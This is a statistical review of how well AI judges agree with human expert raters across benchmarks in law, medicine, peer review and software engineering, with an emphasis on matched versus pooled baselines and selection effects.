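To choose a judge for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three AI models check two answers to each of 101 tasks, one from GPT-5 and one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared each AI model with each expert separately and averaged the results, so a model's agreement with the experts can be compared directly with the experts' agreement with each other.

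| | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and an expert | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini and an expert | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and an expert | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The two experts | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agree with an expert slightly more than the other expert does when agreement is measured by kappa, but slightly less when it is measured by macro F1. The two statistics should not conflict like this. Macro F1 can be at most (1 + kappa)/2, and the judges' figures fit that limit. For example, GPT-4.1's kappa of 0.605 allows a macro F1 of up to 0.803. But the experts' kappa of 0.589 allows at most 0.795, and the paper reports 0.813.

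The experts' macro F1 and kappa therefore can't both come from the same pooled labels. One may be an error, or the researchers may have calculated one differently, for example by averaging over tasks. If the macro F1 is right, the experts' kappa is at least 0.626, and they agree with each other more than any judge agrees with them. If the kappa is right, two of the judges agree with the experts slightly more than the experts agree with each other.

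PRBench averages 17.6 criteria per task, so the check covered about 3,500 labels per rater, and each kappa has a margin of error of at least 0.03. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini score too close to the experts to be ranked against them, while Haiku scores below the experts on both statistics. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. With an expert kappa of 0.589, a perfect judge could reach about 0.77, and none of the three models came near that.

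GPT-4.1 also graded HealthBench, where its chance-corrected agreement with a physician was only 0.42. The experts also agreed with one another much less on HealthBench (0.34) than on PRBench (0.59). This suggests that GPT-4.1 scored higher on PRBench because the labels there are easier to reproduce, not because it understands law and finance better than medicine.

### Replies to users with psychosis

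Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested AI judges on replies to people with delusions or hallucinations. With advice from three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply validates the delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. They chose yes-or-no questions partly because an earlier study using a ten-point scale had found very little agreement between judges and people.

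The researchers turned published case descriptions into 16 first-person messages and collected replies from four models. Two people each checked all 64 replies against the seven criteria, producing 448 labels per person, and their kappa was 0.80. They then discussed their differences and recorded a consensus.

| Compared with the consensus | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Majority vote of the three judges | 0.74 |
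| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |

A judge as accurate as one of the two raters would have a kappa between 0.80 and 0.89 with the consensus, depending on how often the raters reached the right answer through discussion. All three judges fall below that range. Sampling error could explain why Gemini's kappa of 0.75 is below 0.80, but not Kimi's much larger gap. The majority vote was no better than Gemini alone, probably because the two weaker judges could outvote Gemini.

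Agreement varied widely between criteria. Gemini's kappa was 1.00 on whether the reply failed to recommend professional help, which Reese and colleagues consider the least ambiguous criterion. The lowest kappa for a single judge on any criterion was 0.34, for Kimi. The majority vote's kappa was also 0.34 on whether a reply embellishes the delusion, which is a more abstract question. Two people would probably disagree more on that criterion too, so their overall kappa of 0.80 is the wrong baseline for it. The kappas for individual criteria are also imprecise because each criterion had only 64 labels.

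Neither rater had clinical training, although clinicians guided them. The study therefore shows how closely AI judges agree with lay raters who apply clinicians' criteria. A psychiatrist might disagree with those raters about whether a reply validates a delusion.

*EUDAIMONIA* shows how much a judge's average agreement with annotators can depend on the criteria tested. In its first check, the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, came within about two percentage points of the annotators' agreement with one another, but some criteria had few examples. A second check used 20 replies for each of nine criteria. The annotators agreed with one another on 86.7% of these replies (kappa 0.73), while the judge agreed with an annotator 82.2% of the time (kappa 0.65). The judge's agreement was only 70% on flattery and on deferring to the user. The kappa for another judge, GPT-5.4, fell from 0.60 in the first check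 to 0.44 in the second.

### Judges that fall within the experts' range

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* defines an AI judge as reliable if its kappa with the majority label of five experts falls within the range of kappas between pairs of those experts. The judges give yes-or-no labels for whether a model recalled a published formula from memory and whether a proposed law is scientifically valid. They use a five-level scale to rate how much of a hidden law's structure a model recovered.

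| Task | Judge with pooled label | Pairs of experts, average and range | Estimate for another expert with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from memory | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.88) | 0.87 |
| Scientific validity | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) | 0.93 |
| Recovered structure | 0.84 | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) | 0.90 |

All three judges pass, but the test is lenient. Five experts form ten pairs, and a judge only has to do as well as the pair that agreed least. The judge of scientific validity passes with a kappa equal to the lowest of the ten. Adding experts could widen the range of kappas but not narrow it.

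Using a pooled label makes the test easier still. The last column estimates how well another expert would agree with that label, assuming that experts make mistakes independently and, for the yes-or-no tasks, that yes and no are equally common. Every judge falls 0.06 to 0.11 below this estimate. The shortfall is clearest for scientific validity, where the judge's margin of error is 0.05. For recall from memory, the margin is 0.11, so the judge could agree with the label as well as an expert would.

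The paper's comparison with individual experts could show whether these shortfalls are real, but it gives only one range for all three tasks instead of an average for each.

For every task, the researchers took 15 items from each of nine models and spread them across the judge's verdicts, so that rare verdicts appeared often enough to check. This sampling stops one label from dominating the kappa, but the results describe agreement on a sample chosen to include borderline cases, not the judge's typical agreement across the whole benchmark. The experts saw neither the judge's label nor the model's name.

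### A high match rate with a low alpha

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows that two measures of expert agreement can differ widely. Three experts and four AI models answered the same 14 multiple-choice questions about each of 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. At least two of the three experts chose the same option on 310 of the 336 questions (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. The experts' task was similar to grading AI output because they checked a text against set questions, but the texts were papers.

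The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because if three people picked one of four options at random, at least two of them would match 62.5% of the time. With only two options, at least two would always match. The published median and quartiles imply that any two experts gave the same answer to between 64% and 81% of the questions. An alpha of 0.34 means much of this agreement could have come from some options being more popular than others.

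The researchers attribute the low alpha to the small number of raters, since one differing answer out of three has a large effect. But when one expert differs, two of the three pairs do disagree, and alpha is calculated from all 336 questions. The researchers replaced alpha with the average share of matching pairs and tested whether adding a model's answers lowered that share. GPT-5's answers raised it. The new measure doesn't correct for chance, so a model could also do well on it by choosing the most popular option without reading the paper.

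Alpha also doesn't reflect how serious each disagreement is, at least if it treats all mismatches equally. Experts directly contradicted each other on only four of the 336 questions, for example when one concluded that a paper supported a causal link and another that it refuted one. Many other disagreements were milder, such as whether a sample was large enough. The four contradictions may matter more than either summary figure to a researcher deciding whether to trust a panel's overall conclusions.

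### Thirty documents and one expert

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) tested AI judges on ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, two automated methods and a legal expert each selected passages that might explain why the court had found a violation. A second expert read the 30 resulting documents and decided whether the passages supported the court's finding and whether they were enough to reach it. Three open-weight models, including Llama 3.1, answered the same questions.

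The judges' kappas with the second expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. The highest, Llama's 0.40, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71, which is compatible both with almost no agreement and with more agreement than PRBench's two experts reached. Only two of the study's 18 intervals lie entirely above zero. Namazov and colleagues conclude that open-weight models are not yet reliable enough to serve as judges in law, but the sample is too small to show whether they are.

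Only one expert rated the documents, so there is also no agreement among experts to compare the judges with. Llama's kappa of 0.40 would be close to the ceiling of about 0.45 if a second rater had a kappa of 0.20 with the first, but it would be poor if the two had a kappa of 0.80, which would put the ceiling at 0.89. Four legal experts had worked through twelve pilot decisions and resolved their disagreements to settle the guidelines, which suggests that lawyers don't find the task straightforward.

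A larger check would be expensive, since the expert work on these ten cases cost thousands of euros. Estimating a kappa of 0.40 to within 0.10 would take about 320 documents, each rated by two experts.

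## Studies in which experts give scores

Researchers who ask several experts to score the same answers often average the scores before comparing them with a judge's. The judge can then agree with the average more closely than two experts agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than a single expert, as with majority labels. Several studies compare these two unmatched kinds of agreement, and others omit a detail that readers need to interpret the result.

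### Research ideas

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightPro*, used AI judges to score AI-generated research ideas. To check the judges, three experts scored 72 ideas on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness, without knowing which AI system had produced each one. Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The best of five judges, GPT-6 Astra, correlated with the experts at 0.59, and the weakest, Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.43.

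Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra's scores match an expert's roughly as closely as a second expert's would. Whether this is true depends on how they calculated the correlation of 0.59. The paper doesn't specify whether they correlated the judge's scores with each expert's scores separately or with the three experts' average score for each idea. The table shows what the formulas for noisy ratings imply in each case.

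| What the judge's 0.59 refers to | Expected result for another expert | Ceiling | Judge's correlation with error-free scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| The average of three experts | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

A single expert's scores would correlate with error-free scores at 0.75, so GPT-6 Astra is either slightly more accurate than a typical expert or clearly less accurate. These estimates assume that the experts make independent errors, but the problem doesn't depend on that assumption. If three experts correlate at 0.57 with one another and use similar spreads of scores, and the judge correlates at 0.59 with their average, then its average correlation with the individual experts can only be about 0.50.

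Seventy-two ideas are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.59 from one of 0.57. For one quality, the 95% confidence interval around 0.59 runs from about 0.41 to 0.72.

The judges also had related papers to consult when scoring most of the qualities, while the experts saw only the task and the idea. This could have lowered agreement between judges and experts without making the judges less accurate. On the other hand, agreement may partly reflect a shared preference for detail. When Liu and colleagues had a system expand its ideas into fuller proposals, the judges' average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, although the central ideas had not changed. The 72 ideas came from six systems that used different formats, so experts and judges could both have rewarded the more detailed ones.

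GPT-6 Astra also generated all 72 ideas, working within the six systems. If it scored them all too high by the same amount, the correlation would not change. The check therefore does not show whether GPT-6 Astra would compare its own ideas fairly with another model's.

### Emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied AI replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They measured how much each reply comforted the user, offered another way to see the situation, and endorsed the user's account of events. Endorsement can sound supportive while reinforcing a mistaken or distressing interpretation. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 replies, and the researchers compared two AI judges' scores with the raters' average scores. The figures below are kappas with quadratic weights, except the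 last column, which is an estimate from the formulas for noisy ratings.

| Quality | The two experts | Qwen3.8-Max with their average | Claude Sonnet 5 with their average | Another expert with their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Chi and colleagues warn against concluding from such figures that the judges outperform the experts, because averaging removes some of the experts' individual variation. For reframing, for example, Qwen's 0.71 is higher than the experts' 0.69, but another expert would probably have reached about 0.75.

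Averaging doesn't fully explain the results for endorsement. It would raise an expert's expected kappa from 0.40 to only 0.48, well below the judges' 0.63 and 0.65. The judges may have applied the written definitions more consistently than the experts did. Or one expert may have been quicker to see endorsement than the other. This would lower the kappa between the experts, while a judge with an intermediate standard could still agree well with their average.

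Chance could also explain part of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true value were 0.64, another expert would have a kappa of about 0.71 with the average, and both judges would be below that. The researchers also chose the replies to include many high and low endorsement scores. A wider spread of scores usually raises agreement, so the figures for both judges and experts would probably be lower on ordinary replies.

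The study also collected ratings from 94 lay people, about three for each reply. When both experts had marked a reply as showing a particular form of endorsement, most of the reply's lay raters noticed it in only 18 of 30 cases. The judges' kappas with the average lay score were between 0.30 and 0.42, much lower than their kappas with the experts, partly because lay ratings are noisier. After a rough correction for noise, the judges are still closer to the experts on comforting and reframing, but there is no clear difference on endorsement. Szymanski and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4, which agreed more often with lay people than with dietitians and psychologists.

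### Clinicians and a jury of models

In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a jury of three models to score responses to medical tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 each rated accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the nine ratings. To validate the jury, they had 20 clinicians rate 56 responses on the same qualities, with at least two clinicians per response. Of these, 31 were clinical notes from the ACI-Bench test and 25 were answers to patients' questions from MEDIQA.

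The AI jury's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with the clinicians' scores, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the version published in *Nature Medicine*, concludes that the jury agreed with clinicians notably more than clinicians agreed with one another on average.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with the clinicians' average score for each response but compared the clinicians with one another in pairs. They also used a version of the intraclass correlation that describes the average of two raters, which makes both figures higher than ordinary correlations. Converted to ordinary correlations, the figures are about 0.31 between the jury and the clinicians' average and about 0.27 between two clinicians.

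If exactly two clinicians rated each response, another clinician's ratings would be expected to correlate with their average at about 0.34. That is 0.51 on the study's own scale, so the jury, at 0.47, would agree with the clinicians slightly less than another clinician would, despite its apparent advantage. The gap would be larger if more than two clinicians had rated some responses.

The sample is too small to establish either result. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and the jury's position relative to the clinicians differs between the two sets of responses.

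| | Clinical notes | Answers to patients | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Pairs of clinicians | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

BERTScore and ROUGE-L are older automatic measures of how closely a response resembles a reference answer. ROUGE-L only looks at overlapping words, but it agreed with clinicians better than the jury did on clinical notes. BERTScore's agreement with clinicians was 0.44, above the clinicians' combined figure of 0.43 for agreement with each other. By the standard applied to the jury, BERTScore would also count as outperforming clinicians. This is a good reason to doubt the standard, especially since the clinicians' baseline includes pairs who had as few as two responses in common.

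### When experts barely agree

In *MedHELM*, choosing the wrong baseline reversed the result. In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), the judge stays ahead after the baseline is corrected, but by much less. The judge is a system that uses Claude to assess "skills", packages of instructions and code that help AI agents do medical research. Two experts scored 75 skills from 0 to 100, and the intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.300. The intraclass correlation between the system's scores and the experts' average was 0.449.

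A third expert would be expected to reach an agreement of about 0.37 with the two experts' average, which shrinks the system's lead from 0.15 to 0.08. The confidence interval for the system's agreement, 0.25 to 0.61, includes 0.37. Hou and colleagues report that the differences between the system's scores and the experts' average had a standard deviation of 9.5 points, compared with 12.4 for the differences between the two experts. If the experts made independent errors of similar size, the differences between a third expert's scores and the average would have a standard deviation of about 10.7.

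The overall result also obscures the system's failure on the 15 skills for academic writing. Its intraclass correlation with the experts on these skills was −0.567, so its scores tended to run in the opposite direction to theirs. The experts disagreed with each other about the appropriate release level for all 15, so their average was a poor guide to the right answer.

Peer review provides much larger samples that show low agreement among experts. Reviewers grade papers rather than the output of AI systems, but an AI reviewer's agreement with human reviewers can also be measured against their agreement with each other. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports correlations between individual reviewers' scores at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

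| Pair of reviewers | Papers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | All ICLR 2026 papers | 0.18 |
| Two people | Sample of 60 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1 and a person | Sample of 60 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a person | Sample of 60 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sample of 60 | 0.49 |

The people and the models are all compared with individual reviewers, so this comparison is matched. GPT-5.1 agrees with a reviewer more than a second reviewer does, and in the same sample Claude Sonnet 4.5 agrees about as much as a second reviewer does. The paper urges caution because the sample is small (60 papers) and because the reviewers gave the scores before discussing the papers with the authors and one another.

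Matching a reviewer is a modest achievement when reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.18, because one reviewer's score then accounts for about 3% of the variation in another's. Under the usual assumptions, a reviewer's score correlates at 0.42 with the average that a very large group of reviewers would give. An AI judge could reach the same correlation by recognising good research or just by sharing reviewers' superficial preferences.

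Conferences collect several reviews of each paper because individual reviews are noisy. If reviewers' scores correlate at 0.18, the average of four scores has a reliability of 0.47, and reaching 0.80 would take about 18 reviewers. Running one AI reviewer 18 times wouldn't give the same benefit, because the model will repeat many of its errors. Combining different models may not help much either. Scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlate at 0.49, but they would correlate at about 0.2 if the models shared only the views that human reviewers share. Much of their agreement must therefore come from preferences or errors that human reviewers don't share.

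In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one model's scores for 50 ICLR papers correlated at 0.62 with the reviewers' average, while another model's correlated at −0.01. If each paper had four reviewers whose scores correlated at 0.18 with one another, an additional reviewer's scores would be expected to correlate at 0.29 with their average, and a perfect judge's at 0.68. The first model would then be close to perfect, which seems unlikely. The reviewers of these 50 papers may have agreed more than usual, the model may have learned during training how the papers were received, or the result may be partly luck, since its confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.77.

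Even when agreement among experts is low, a model's agreement with them can be lower. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people and two models rated the relevance of 280 papers. Kappa was 0.310 between the two people, but ranged from −0.008 to 0.172 between a person and a model. The models' ratings also varied less than the people's, which makes it harder to separate the most relevant papers from the rest.

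### When raters agree almost perfectly

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the AI judges LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correlated with the average of nine raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. Noisy ratings can't explain these low correlations, because the raters correlated with one another at 0.967.

After correcting for noise in the ratings, the MedHELM jury's correlation with the clinicians' average is about 0.47, while Qwen's correlation is still 0.34. The jury's uncorrected correlation was 0.31, slightly lower than Qwen's, but the highest it could have reached was about 0.65.

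The paper doesn't identify the nine annotators or describe them as experts, so the study compares judges with people of unknown qualifications. The task may have needed little expertise. The responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, and half were no longer than 77 characters. Such answers are often plainly wrong, which could help explain why the annotators agreed so closely, even though they used a 100-point scale and some questions called for creative writing.

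Both judges scored too high, by an average of 23 points for LLaMA and 10 for Qwen. Adding the same number of points to every score wouldn't lower a correlation, so they must also have ordered the responses differently from the annotators. LLaMA did especially badly on mathematics, where its correlation was 0.03, compared with Qwen's 0.51. Repeating the judgments wouldn't have helped, because LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses and Qwen for 92.3%. Both are small models that run on a local computer, and their results don't show how well a leading current model would do.

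### When the experts' agreement is missing

*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on drafting appeal judgments for Chinese courts. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the drafts from 0 to 5 on four qualities, and four legal experts reviewed a random sample of 50 cases to validate the AI judge. The judge's rank correlations with the experts were 0.770 for reaching the right verdict, 0.710 for logical reasoning, 0.630 for applying the law and 0.453 for handling the facts. Its kappa was 0.452 on whether the appeal court should reverse the earlier ruling.

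Yang and colleagues call the correlations strong to very strong and the kappa of 0.452 substantial, although that kappa is only "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. They also stress that every correlation is statistically significant, but this means only that the true correlations are unlikely to be zero. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation on facts runs from about 0.20 to 0.65.

The researchers don't report how well the four experts agreed with one another on these scores. The next table shows why that matters, assuming that all four experts scored every case and that the researchers compared the judge with the experts' average score.

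| Correlation between two experts | Another expert with the average of four | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The judge's 0.453 on the facts would be better than another expert's result if two experts correlate at 0.2, but worse if they correlate at 0.4. Its 0.770 on the verdict would be better than another expert's result if two experts correlate at 0.6, but not at 0.8.

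The experts probably agreed most closely on the verdict, because the scoring rules leave little room for opinion. Any draft that upholds a ruling the real court reversed, or reverses one it upheld, must get zero. The judge's highest correlation could therefore be one of its weaker results when compared with agreement among the experts. The same may be true of the kappa of 0.452. If the label used for that kappa only records whether a draft upholds or reverses the earlier ruling, two lawyers should almost always agree on it.

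The paper reports a kappa of 0.827 for a different task, in which legal experts checked information that a model had extracted from real court judgments. Lawyers could agree closely about what a court decided and still disagree about how well an AI system had argued the case.

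## Re-analyses of published ratings by several people

When researchers publish every rater's score instead of one pooled label per item, others can make comparisons the original study left out. They can hold out one rater at a time to get a matched baseline, or check whether an AI judge does better on items that people agree about.

Most of these re-analyses group the items by how closely the raters agreed, then compare the judge with the raters on each group of items. This takes little work because the ratings already exist. But the re-analyses usually use the same ratings to group the items and to set the human baseline, which can make a judge look better or worse than a person when the two are equally good.

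### Splitting items by agreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) started this line of work with *Beyond Correlation*. For each item, they calculated the share of raters who chose the majority label, or the median score for ratings on a scale. Within each group of items, they then compared people's agreement with one another to the judge's agreement with the pooled label.

The pattern is clearest in MNLI, a set of sentence pairs that can be labelled without professional expertise. Five people labelled each pair according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet then labelled the same pairs. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

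| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | People with one another | Judge with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all pairs, Sonnet seems to do as well as people, but it does much worse than they do on pairs where people agree and much better on pairs where they disagree. Mistral Large 2 showed the same pattern when it scored the coherence of SummEval's news summaries. Its alpha with the experts' median was 0.35 on summaries that all three experts scored the same and 0.55 on the most disputed ones, where the experts' alpha with one another was 0.19.

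Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create an illusion that AI judges approximate the human majority, and they demonstrate this with simulated raters. If two people give opposite labels to every item in a group, they never match, while a program that picks one of the two labels at random will match each of them half the time, so it appears to agree with people better than they agree with each other, even though it ignores the items.

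### Why an extra person would show the same pattern

The comparison is just as misleading on items where all the human raters agree. Their alpha is 1.00 only because the researchers selected items with no disagreement, and an additional human rater would not reach 1.00 either.

Suppose three people label equally hard answers as pass or fail, and each person is independently right about 85% of the time. Suppose also that a fourth person is equally accurate.

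| | All three agree | The three split | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Match rate between two of the three | 100% | 33% | 75% |
| Fourth person's match rate with the majority | 85% | 75% | 81% |

The fourth person looks 15 points worse than the others on answers where the others agree, and 42 points better on answers where they split. In this example, the others split because someone made a mistake, not because those answers are harder than the rest.

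A held-out baseline over all the items avoids this selection effect, and the published MNLI figures are detailed enough to estimate one. An annotator would match the majority of the other four on about 84% of pairs, with half credit for ties. Sonnet matched the majority of all five on 82%. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the estimate for an annotator is also about 84%, but Sonnet reached only 76%. Sonnet was therefore clearly worse than an extra annotator on SNLI and slightly worse on MNLI, even though its alpha on MNLI was higher than the annotators' own.

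Some of the apparent effect of difficulty on judges may also come from selection. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people rate each of about 30,000 possible next turns in a conversation. A judge that answered yes or no agreed with the most common human label 75.5% of the time when only two people had chosen it, 80% when three or four had, and 93% when all five had. They conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of how difficult an item is. That may be true, but in the example, where every item is equally difficult, the fourth person's match rate also rises, from 75% to 85%. Measuring a held-out person's agreement in the same way would show how the judge's rise compares with a person's.

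Splitting the items can also leave groups in which almost every label is the same, which lowers alpha even when raters nearly always match. In MT-Bench, Elangovan and colleagues found 26 comparisons between Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 on which all the raters agreed, and the raters preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of them. GPT-4 matched the raters on 85% of the 26, but its alpha with them was −0.05.

### Comparing the spread of ratings

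A pooled label doesn't show whether people were unanimous or divided. For ratings that depend on taste, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the spread of people's scores with the spread of the judge's. They group items by their median human score, then calculate how often people gave each score in each group and how often the judge did.

The distance between the two distributions is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

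JS(P, M) = ½ KL(P, Q) + ½ KL(M, Q)

P is the distribution of people's scores, M is the judge's and Q is the average of the two. KL(P, Q) is the sum of P(c) × log₂(P(c) / Q(c)) over every possible score c. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no scores in common. The final measure averages the results across bins, giving more weight to bins with more items.

Suppose people gave the items in one bin a 4 half the time and a 5 half the time, while the judge always gave a 4. Q is then 0.75 for a 4 and 0.25 for a 5. KL is 0.21 for the people and 0.42 for the judge, so the divergence is 0.31.

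Comparing the distributions of scores can reveal faults that can't be seen in a single correlation. Mistral never gave a summary the lowest score for coherence and almost never gave the highest, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. A developer could try to correct this by changing the prompt.

The measure can also miss serious errors. If the judge swapped the scores of a good and a bad summary within the same bin, the distributions would stay the same. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can hide mismatches on individual items, and recommend it as a supplement to results split by agreement. It also penalises a judge for being more consistent than people, as in the example above. That makes sense for predicting the range of people's reactions, but not for choosing the best single score.

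### Three datasets from software engineering

The most thorough re-analysis so far is by He and colleagues, who reused ratings from three studies of AI judges in software engineering. In each case, they started with the judge that had performed best in the original study.

| Task | Items | People per item | Scale | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | 1 to 5 | GPT-4-turbo |
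| Commit messages, which describe a change to code | 400 | 6 | 0 to 4 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | 1 to 5 | Mistral Large |

The readability raters were computer science students and the commit-message raters were volunteers, so these baselines don't necessarily describe professional developers.

The six raters of commit messages often disagreed. They scored how well each message described what had changed and how well it explained why, and were unanimous on only 8.5% of messages for "what" and 21% for "why". On about half of the messages, which He et al. call low-consensus, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. On code summaries, all three raters gave different scores for only 3% to 12% of items, depending on the criterion and programming language.

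They measured the judge's standing in three ways, all using ordinal alpha:

raw gap = agreement among people − judge's agreement with the pooled label

matched gap = held-out person's agreement with the pooled label of the others − judge's agreement with the pooled label

pairwise gap = average agreement between two people − average agreement between the judge and one person

A positive gap means that people agree with each other more than the judge agrees with them. The raw gap uses the unmatched comparison that many studies make, which favours the judge. The matched gap corrects this by holding out each person in turn, and the pairwise gap corrects it by not pooling ratings at all.

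### GPT-4 on disputed commit messages

GPT-4 appeared to outperform the human raters most clearly on the 200 low-consensus messages for "why". Its alpha with the median of the six ratings was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with one another was 0.40. The raw gap (the raters' alpha minus GPT-4's) was −0.24 before rounding, which seems to show that GPT-4 judged disputed messages much better than people did.

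A held-out person had an alpha of 0.57 with the median of the other five. That reduces GPT-4's lead to 0.06, which is no longer statistically significant. About 0.17 of the original lead came from comparing GPT-4 with a pooled label while comparing people with other individuals. The formulas for noisy ratings predict a correction of about this size. Under them, a person who correlates at 0.40 with each of five others will correlate at about 0.55 with their average.

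In the pairwise comparison, GPT-4 still agrees with the six people more than they agree with one another, by a small but significant 0.07. However, the researchers had selected these messages because the six people disagreed about them, which lowers the people's agreement with one another but not necessarily GPT-4's agreement with them.

To remove this effect, He and colleagues let three of the raters decide which messages were disputed and used only the other three for the labels and the baseline. They repeated this for all 20 ways of dividing the raters, and GPT-4's average lead fell to 0.03. In another check, the five remaining raters selected the disputed messages and supplied the label used to score GPT-4 and the held-out person. The person was ahead by 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 behind to 0.12 ahead. On these messages, GPT-4 was about as good as one of the volunteers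 at predicting what the others would say.

### A person in the judge's place

Holding out one person doesn't solve the problem when there are only three raters. On the code summaries where all three disagreed about whether the content was adequate, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median rating was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The held-out baseline was close to zero in both languages, and GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher in each.

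He and colleagues tested whether a person would appear to win in the same way. They took one rater out of the panel and treated that person as the judge. They used the other two raters' ratings to identify the disputed summaries and to obtain both the pooled label and the human baseline.

| Lead over the two remaining raters on disputed summaries | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| A person in the judge's place | 0.48 | 0.39 |
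| GPT-4-turbo | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The person appeared to beat the panel by more than GPT-4-turbo did, even though the person was an ordinary member of the panel. A judge's lead on disputed items is therefore evidence that the judge is better than people only if it exceeds the lead a person would get from the same selection.

Selection also explains part of the judges' shortfall on unanimous items, where the standard baseline is 1.00. When commit messages were selected for unanimity among five raters, the held-out sixth rater's alpha was 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still significantly worse than the held-out rater, but its shortfall was smaller than against the standard baseline. On readability, the same check reduced Mistral Large's shortfall from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

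### Newer models

Results over all the items are more dependable because the items weren't selected by how much raters agreed on them. He and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the three datasets. The table gives each judge's alpha with the pooled label next to the held-out person's alpha.

| Task and criterion | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
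|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Python summaries, fluency | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
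| Commit messages, what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Every judge in the table scores below the held-out person on every row. The original judges' pairwise gaps are in the same direction, and their confidence intervals exclude zero on every row except readability. The newer models are not consistently better than the older ones. Opus 4.8 beats the original judge on four of the nine rows, and the other two models each do so on two.

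These results don't show that newer models understand code less well, because the comparison favoured the original judges. He et al. reused the original studies' prompts word for word, and those studies had picked their best judge from several candidates on the same ratings. Alpha is also lower when a judge ranks items in the right order but scores them more strictly than people do. Adjusting the prompt to match the raters' standards might improve results considerably, especially for conciseness, where the same models did far better on Python than on Java.

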